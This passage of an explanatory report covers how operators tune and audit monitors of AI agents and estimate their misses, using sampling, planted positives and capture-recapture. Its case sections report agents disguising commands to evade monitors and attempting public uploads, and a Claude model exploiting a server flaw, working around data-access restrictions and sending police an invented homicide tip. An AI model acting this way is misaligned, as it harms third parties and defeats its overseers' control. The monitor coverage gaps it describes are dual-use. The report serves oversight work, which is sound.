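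The largest increase in false alarms, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came from replacing a raw Mistral model with its chat version, although the ranking score fell by only 0.006. In the running example, this would send about 151,000 benign sessions to review each month instead of 10,000. An update between two versions of the Mistral chat model cut detection from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in the ranking score. Eight of the 11 large changes came from a group of tests that mostly turned raw models into chat models, which is a bigger step than most updates to a deployed model.

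Changing a model can also worsen a probe's ranking. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that fine-tuning reduced a probe's ranking score by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54% of cases, while storing the model's weights at lower precision did so in only 1 to 3%. Shire and Kim saw smaller declines after fine-tuning and could not explain the difference.

Duan repaired the damaged probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones. In Shire and Kim's tests, this kind of mapping did not reliably restore the false alarm rate. They restored it more reliably with a simpler repair, which was to run 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold using their scores. This brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target. The reset didn't always restore the detection rate, which for the Mistral model with the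 largest increase in false alarms was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset.

These studies used prompts, which stay the same when the model changes. An agent's misbehavior comes from the model, so a new version may misbehave in ways that no stored transcript contains. The developer therefore needs new positive examples generated with the new model.

### What each change does to the thresholds

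| Change | Pass threshold | Alarm threshold | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives become more common | Too high, so too many sessions pass | Too high, so some sessions go to review unnecessarily | Enough to estimate the new prevalence |
| The monitored model changes | Misses or reviews may rise | False alarms may rise | Positives made with the new model |
| The agent gets new tools or tasks | New misbehavior may score below it | New harmless behavior may score above it | Positives that involve the new tools or tasks |
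| The monitor changes | No longer valid | No longer valid | None, if the operator kept a labelled tuning sample |

A change in prevalence is the simplest to handle because the base-rate correction gives the new thresholds. For the tenfold rise considered earlier, the raw alarm threshold falls from 0.999995 to about 0.99995, and the pass threshold also falls. A threshold set to limit the miss rate or the false alarm rate doesn't need to change, because those rates don't depend on prevalence.

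A new monitor can use a different scale, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The labels remain valid because the sessions haven't changed, and the operator can rescore those sessions with the new monitor as long as it wasn't trained on them. Changing the monitor's prompt or moving to a new version of its language model also counts as a change of monitor.

After any of these changes, the operator can reset the false alarm rate using recent traffic, nearly all of which is benign, but can't measure the new miss rate this way. Resetting the false alarm rate would have prevented most of the excess false alarms in Gao's AgentDojo test, where the rate reached twice its 10% limit.

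### The price of updating

Retraining a monitor can make it miss cases that the old version caught. *STRAL* (Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses for classifiers that decide which security alerts to show an analyst. When the paper's system detects a change in the classifier's scores, it requests labels for up to 50 recent alerts, half of them near the threshold and half with the highest scores. It then trains the classifier further on these labeled alerts, keeping the threshold fixed.

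On their largest data set, 16,077 of about 845,000 alerts were important. The table compares several ways of updating the classifier.

| Policy | Important alerts caught | Detections lost | Detections gained | False alarms | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 5,805 (36%) | – | – | 1,400 | 0 |
| Update when scores change | 6,477 (40%) | 2,328 | 3,000 | 3,517 | 2,000 |
| The same, but test each update on past labels first | 5,805 (36%) | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 3,550 |
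| Update on a fixed schedule, with random labels | 7,187 (45%) | 835 | 2,217 | 3,035 | 2,000 |

Updating when scores changed produced a net gain of 672 detections, after accounting for 2,328 that were lost. Recall rose from 18% to 32% on alert types missing from the original training data but fell from 52% to 47% on familiar types. The test on past labels prevented these losses by rejecting all 71 proposed updates, so the 3,550 labels had no effect. With the same number of labels, updating on a fixed schedule caught more of the important alerts than updating when scores changed, lost fewer detections and raised fewer false alarms. On another data set, however, the fixed schedule used 2,000 labels without changing any decisions.

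Running the old version alongside the new one would avoid the losses. If Ndichu and colleagues had flagged every alert that either the original classifier or the score-triggered version flagged, they would have caught 8,805 important alerts (55%) with 4,322 false alarms.

Important alerts made up 1.9% of this data set, about 190 times the running example's prevalence of one in 10,000, and the labels arrived instantly and without errors. At the running example's prevalence, a random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain an average of 0.2 positives. A company with so few positives would have to retrain mostly on constructed ones.

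### The cost of escalating everything new

A strict novelty rule is most expensive just after a release, when many sessions are unfamiliar and nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose 10% of the company's sessions use a new tool. Reviewing all 100,000 of these sessions would cost 1,000,000 a month and keep more than 100 reviewers busy, which is far beyond the queue's capacity.

At the usual prevalence, these sessions contain ten positives. If the monitor works as well on the new tool as on the old ones, it flags eight of them, so the extra reviews catch two more and save 200,000. If the monitor misses all ten, reviewing every session only breaks even. Full review is therefore worthwhile only if the new tool also makes misbehavior more common. Even without a release, a novelty filter that flags 1% of ordinary sessions would roughly double the review queue.

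Using a sample takes much less work. The order-statistic rule requires 299 benign sessions to keep false alarms within 1% at 95% confidence, and sessions with the new tool would supply that many in a few hours. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring sessions in case the tool has made misbehavior common. To limit the miss rate to 10%, the developer also needs at least 29 independent positives that involve the tool, most of which would probably have to be constructed.

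### When to retune and what to do in the meantime

An operator could use the following procedure:

1. Record which model versions, tools, kinds of task and session lengths the tuning sample covers. Treat any session outside this range as unfamiliar, whatever its score.
2. Before a planned change to the agent or monitor, rescore the stored sessions, make any new positives the change requires, and choose new thresholds.
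3. Every day, compare the share of sessions above each threshold with the expected share, separately for each model version, tool and range of lengths. The company in the running example should see about 336 flagged sessions a day. It should retune if that number doubles or halves.
4. Rescore a fixed set of known positives after every change to the monitor or the monitored model, and retune if recall falls. The daily count can't replace this check, because if the monitor stopped catching positives altogether, the number of flagged sessions would fall only from 10,079 to 9,999 a month.
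5. Run the old and new monitors side by side before retiring the old one, and count the known positives that each catches and the other misses.

The operator should turn off automatic alarms for a new kind of session until it has data to support a threshold, because the false alarm rate could be 15% instead of 1%. Passing all these sessions without review would be worse, so the safest default is to release the new model or tool to only as many sessions as the second stage can read, and to review all of them. If the new model or tool is already widely released, the operator can require human approval for the agent's riskiest actions and review the highest-scoring 1% of the new sessions and a random sample of the rest. It should rank new sessions separately from old ones, because if the new sessions score higher overall, they would push older kinds of session out of the review queue.

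## Estimating what the monitor misses in use

A company that reviews only flagged sessions can measure its monitor's precision but not its miss rate. In the running example, reviewers would confirm the same 80 positives among the flagged sessions if the monitor had missed 2,000 positives instead of 20. The miss rate would then be 96% instead of 20%, but all the extra positives would be among the 989,921 sessions that nobody read.

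Medical researchers use the term verification bias for the error that arises when a test's result determines which patients get the definitive examination. If a clinic takes biopsies only after a suspicious scan, every cancer it knows about had a suspicious scan, so the scan appears to miss nothing. To learn the real miss rate, the clinic has to examine some patients whose scans looked normal. For the same reason, a company has to read some of the sessions its monitor passed.

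### Auditing passed sessions at random

Suppose reviewers read n passed sessions, chosen at random, and find no positives. If a share r of all passed sessions are positives, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit on r at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 3,000 checks that find no positives, up to 0.1% of passed sessions, or about 990, could still be positives. The running example has only 100 positives in all, so the company learns almost nothing from the audit. If the monitor missed 20 positives, an audit of this size would have a 94% chance of finding none of them.

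To show that there are at most 20 misses, reviewers would need to check about 150,000 cases and find no misses. At ten minutes each, that is a month's work for about 156 people. The company would probably not get this result, because a sample that large would contain three of the 20 misses on average and would have only about a 4% chance of containing none. If reviewers did find three, they would estimate 20 misses in total, with a 95% interval from 4 to 58, which corresponds to a miss rate between 5% and 42%.

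The company can spread the 150,000 checks over a year, which takes about 13 reviewers. This puts an upper bound of 20 a month on the average number of misses, but only if the agent, its tasks and the monitor stay much the same all year.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognize every positive they read. If they recognize only a share s, the number of clean checks needed to rule out a rate r becomes:

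n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − sr)

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a task that lets the agent see the answer. Assuming that people catch 80% of flaws and an AI scanner catches 50%, they needed about 75 clean transcripts read by people, or about 120 read by the scanner, to rule out a flaw that appears in 5% of transcripts. It is reasonable to assume that people miss some flaws, because their reviewers found some difficult or impossible to identify without the scanner's help.

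With s = 0.8, the company in the running example would need about 187,500 clean checks instead of 150,000. If reviewers share the monitor's blind spots, the true number is higher.

### Sampling suspicious sessions more heavily

A random audit spends most of its checks on sessions with very low scores. In stratified sampling, the company instead divides the passed sessions into bands by score and samples some bands more heavily than others. If band h contains N_h sessions, and reviewers read n_h of them and find k_h positives, then:

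estimated misses = Σ N_h × k_h/n_h

Each miss that reviewers find stands for N_h/n_h misses in its band. The estimate is correct on average as long as reviewers read a random sample from every band. When misses are rare, the estimate's error is smallest if n_h is proportional to N_h√p_h, where p_h is the share of positives in the band. The company doesn't know p_h, so it has to guess.

The table compares three ways of allocating 50,000 checks, using the invented scores from the earlier plot of miss rate against share escalated. Of the 20 misses in that example, 10 are among the 40,000 highest-scoring passed sessions and 4 are among the 800,000 lowest-scoring.

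| Design | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimate | Misses still possible among the lowest 800,000 if reviewers find none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1 | 19 | 59 |
| Best possible allocation across five bands | 3 | 14 | 90 |
| Read the top 40,000 and sample 10,000 of the rest | 10 | 31 | 285 |

Reading all of the top 40,000 sessions finds by far the most misses, which the company can use to limit harm and improve the monitor. But it gives the worst estimate of total misses, because few checks remain for the other 950,000 sessions. Even the best allocation reduces the standard error by only about a quarter, and more than half of its checks still have to go to the lowest band, where the monitor is most confident.

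Importance sampling gives each session its own probability of selection. Let q_i be the probability that a single draw picks session i, and let z_i be 1 if the session is a positive and 0 if it is benign. With n draws:

estimated misses = (1/n) Σ zᵢ/qᵢ

With 50,000 draws, a miss in a session with an average chance of selection counts as about 20 misses. A miss counts as two if its session is ten times as likely to be drawn, and as about 200 if its session is a tenth as likely. A single miss found in a low-scoring session can therefore multiply the estimate. If the company never draws sessions below a certain score, the estimate leaves out any misses in those sessions.

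Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They divide the cases into strata, give each stratum a number of checks proportional to its size, and use importance sampling within it. They prove that this is at least as accurate as importance sampling alone if and only if:

Σ (r_j − w_j)T_j + Var(π) ≥ 0

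Here w_j is stratum j's share of all cases, and r_j is the share of draws that importance sampling alone would take from it. T_j is the variance of the weighted results within the stratum, and Var(π) measures how much the error rate differs between strata. When errors are very rare, Var(π) is tiny, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how the method reallocates the draws. If a company used score bands as its strata, the 10,000 highest-scoring passed sessions would get only 1% of the checks. The company would do better to define strata by tool or type of task and use the scores to guide sampling within each one.

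On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong on 1% of images, the combined method had a mean squared error about a ninth of that from random sampling when each used 100 labels. On a small breast cancer data set, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did 1.65 times better. But on another set of digits, importance sampling alone was clearly the best of the three. The lowest classifier error rate across the six data sets was 0.44%, over 200 times the share of positives among passed sessions in the running example.

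Developers also use scores to search for problems without estimating how many there are. LASER, a method from OpenAI, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. A search like this may find more misses than an audit, but the developer can't estimate a miss rate from the results unless it knows how likely the search was to select each conversation.

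### Planting known positives in live traffic

A company can also insert constructed positives into its traffic and count how many reviewers confirm. It should follow them all the way to the final decision. If the monitor flags 80% of them and reviewers recognize 80% of those, the system as a whole catches only 64%. The company can then estimate the number of real positives:

estimated positives = real positives confirmed ÷ share of planted positives confirmed

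Estimating misses from planted positives takes far less work than a random audit. If reviewers confirm 64 real positives and 64% of the planted ones, the estimate is 100 real positives, 36 of them undetected. With only 50 planted sessions, 32 of them confirmed, the 95% interval for the share confirmed runs from 49% to 77%, which corresponds to between 83 and 130 real positives.

The estimate is valid only if planted positives are as easy to catch as real ones. If the system catches only 32% of real positives, the 64 confirmed cases imply 200 positives instead of 100, and the planted results would not show this. A random audit is a weak check. With 20 misses among the passed sessions, 3,000 random checks would find one only about 6% of the time, so finding even one would give the company reason to suspect that its planted cases are too easy.

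The other 16 undetected positives in this example are easier to find, because they are among the 10,015 flagged sessions that reviewers cleared. Positives are about 80 times as common there as among the passed sessions. If different reviewers reread 3,000 of the cleared sessions, they would come across about five positives, though they might make the same mistakes as the original reviewers.

Past incidents can supply more realistic tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably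 more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The replays are only approximate, since the model doesn't always repeat the same action. They also include only misbehavior that somebody had noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often the monitor misses the rest.

### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. A company can apply this method, called capture–recapture, to two monitors that search the same traffic. Suppose reviewers confirm n₁ positives among one monitor's flags and n₂ among the other's, and m of these are the same sessions. Then:

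estimated positives = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one monitor finds 80 positives, another finds 50, and 40 are common to both, the estimated total is 100. The first monitor caught 40 of the second's 50, or 80%, so its 80 positives are presumably 80% of the total. Together the monitors have found 90, so about ten are still undetected.

According to a review cited in *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026), the two assumptions that fail most often are that the sources are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch. Monitors that share blind spots violate both. Suppose there are 200 positives, 100 blatant and 100 subtle. One monitor catches 80% of the blatant cases, the other independently catches 50% of them, and neither catches any subtle ones. The monitors will again catch about 80 and 50 cases, with about 40 caught by both, so the estimate is still 100. The usual 95% interval, about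 90 to 109, looks precise but excludes the true number.

If the monitors overlap more than they would by chance, the estimate is too low by the same factor. Here the monitors catch 40% and 25% of all positives, so if they were independent, both would catch the same 10%, or 20 cases. They both catch 40, so the estimate is half the true number. If the monitors specialize in different kinds of misbehavior, they overlap less than they would by chance, and the estimate is too high.

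A source that doesn't depend on the transcript is less likely to share the monitor's blind spots. Rafe and Das give an example from road safety, where French researchers compared police records of injuries with a separate registry and concluded that the national police count should be multiplied by 3.4. For AI agents, such a source could be security logs or user complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehavior from how users respond to it. However, users won't react to sabotage they don't notice, so both the monitor and a search of user responses may miss a subtle case.

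### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

Reviewing every flag takes time, so a company might try to estimate the number of positives from the number of flags alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct for errors in a test, subtracts the flags that benign sessions would produce:

prevalence = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the running example, this gives (1.0079% − 1%)/(80% − 1%) = 0.01%, the correct prevalence. But if the company believes that its false alarm rate is 0.9%, an error of only 0.1 percentage points, the estimate rises to about 0.14%, or nearly 1,400 positives a month instead of 100. If it believes that the rate is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. An error in recall matters much less. Assuming 60% instead of 80% changes the estimate only to 0.013%.

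The method would fail even if the company knew both rates exactly. The 100 positives add only 79 flags to the 10,000 that a million benign sessions would produce, while chance alone typically moves the monthly number of flags by about 100, so the estimate has a standard error of about 126 positives when the true count is 100. The company should instead count the positives that reviewers confirm and divide by recall. Reviewers have already removed the false positives from that count, so the estimate is 80/0.8 = 100.

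Rafe and Das show how the formula can work for a rare target. They wanted to count crashes involving a pregnant person in 5,018,079 Texas police reports. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and Jev, the model that answers questions with probabilities, confirmed 5,333 of them. Because most flagged reports were genuine, an error of 0.1 percentage points in Jev's specificity would change this count by only one or two. If Jev had read all five million reports, the same error would have changed it by about 5,000.

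Jev read 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many crashes the word search had missed. After corrections based on human labels, the estimated total was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577. False positives could do the most harm in the unflagged sample. An error of 0.1 percentage points there would add about 500 false cases, or about 5,000 when scaled up to all the unflagged reports. A company that uses a model to audit passed sessions should therefore have a person check every positive the model reports.

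Rafe and Das also compared their count with the number of pregnant drivers expected from birth records. In their reports, officers mentioned the pregnancies of at most 3.1% of these drivers in any year, mainly because they tended to mention a pregnancy when the driver was hurt. Reading the reports more carefully could not recover the others. An audit of agent transcripts has the same limit, since reviewers can't find misbehavior that leaves no sign in the transcript.

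### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI has published more than most developers about a monitor in daily use. In March 2026 it reported monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agents saw and did, including their chain of thought, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. It had raised no alerts at the highest severity level, and OpenAI had found no sabotage, scheming or sandbagging.

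An empty top category is stronger evidence when the monitor is more likely to recognize a severe case. If the traffic contains N severe sessions and the monitor rates each one at the highest level with probability s, the chance of no alerts at that level is (1 − s)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, an empty category means there was at most one severe session if s = 0.8, at most four if s = 0.5, and at most 58 if s = 0.05. OpenAI's result is good evidence that its agents were not often doing severe and obvious harm, but much weaker evidence about an agent that was hiding what it did, because s may be very low for such cases.

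The monitor had also flagged everything that employees reported independently, along with behavior they hadn't reported. A capture–recapture estimate of zero misses from this complete overlap would be unreliable, because employees mostly notice misbehavior that is easy to see, which a monitor will also tend to catch. If the monitor had flagged all of 20 employee reports, for instance, OpenAI could be 95% confident that it caught at least 86% of the misbehavior employees notice, but the reports wouldn't show how much of the other misbehavior it caught.

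A monitor also can't catch anything in sessions it never receives. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on gaps in the system, following a review for METR and Redwood Research. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) gives Rein and Kaufman's estimate that the system covered between 75 and 94% of the traffic from agents running on the company's strongest models. If the monitor in the running example received that share of sessions, its recall over all traffic would fall from 80% to between 60 and 75%, assuming that positives were equally common in the traffic it didn't receive. Auditing passed sessions wouldn't reveal these extra misses, because they wouldn't be among the sessions being audited.

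An empty category also reflects only the models in use at the time. The long-running model that OpenAI paused came later, and in September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. By October, OpenAI was testing its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat the system. The audits are especially useful here because, unlike the incidents and simulated attacks, they can reveal kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought to test for.

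### Misses that come to light later

Some misses are found only by a later search. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests where it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which it discovered only in August 2026 while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. As with the gaps in OpenAI's coverage, auditing the 141,000 transcripts could not have found this incident, because its transcript was not among them.

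A month after publishing its assessment of those incidents, Anthropic disclosed more cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

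Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model used a police tip form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

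Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of these rules could have approved this session, and a reviewer using the same rules might have too.

Delays like this make recent months look better than they were. A count of July's misses made at the end of July would have left out the false tip. The company should record each miss under the date of the session, not the date of discovery, and keep updating the figures for past months. Once it has a year or two of records, it can estimate what share of misses is usually found within a month and scale up the latest count. This correction covers only the kinds of miss that somebody eventually finds.

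Breast cancer screening has a better source of late information about missed cases. PRAIM, a German study published in January 2025, followed 463,094 women who were screened with or without AI support. The AI marked scans that looked normal and warned radiologists when they passed a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI's support and 5.7 without it. Like a monitor's confirmed positives, those figures don't give the miss rate, because they count only the cases that were found. But many missed cancers grow until they cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. Researchers can then match the diagnoses to the earlier scans and count those that the screening program passed.

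The match is imperfect because some cancers that appear between screenings were not visible at the earlier one, and some slow-growing cancers are never detected. Even so, patients' later diagnoses provide labels for passed cases, so no one has to reread hundreds of thousands of normal scans. Cancers are also about 60 times as common in this group as positives are in the running example.

Missed sabotage may never cause visible damage. If an agent weakens a safety test, for example, the result may look like a good score. When the damage is visible, a company can do what the screening programs do and trace security breaches, corrupted data and failed experiments back to the sessions that produced them. To do this, it has to keep the transcripts of sessions the monitor passed and record which session made each change, possibly for years.
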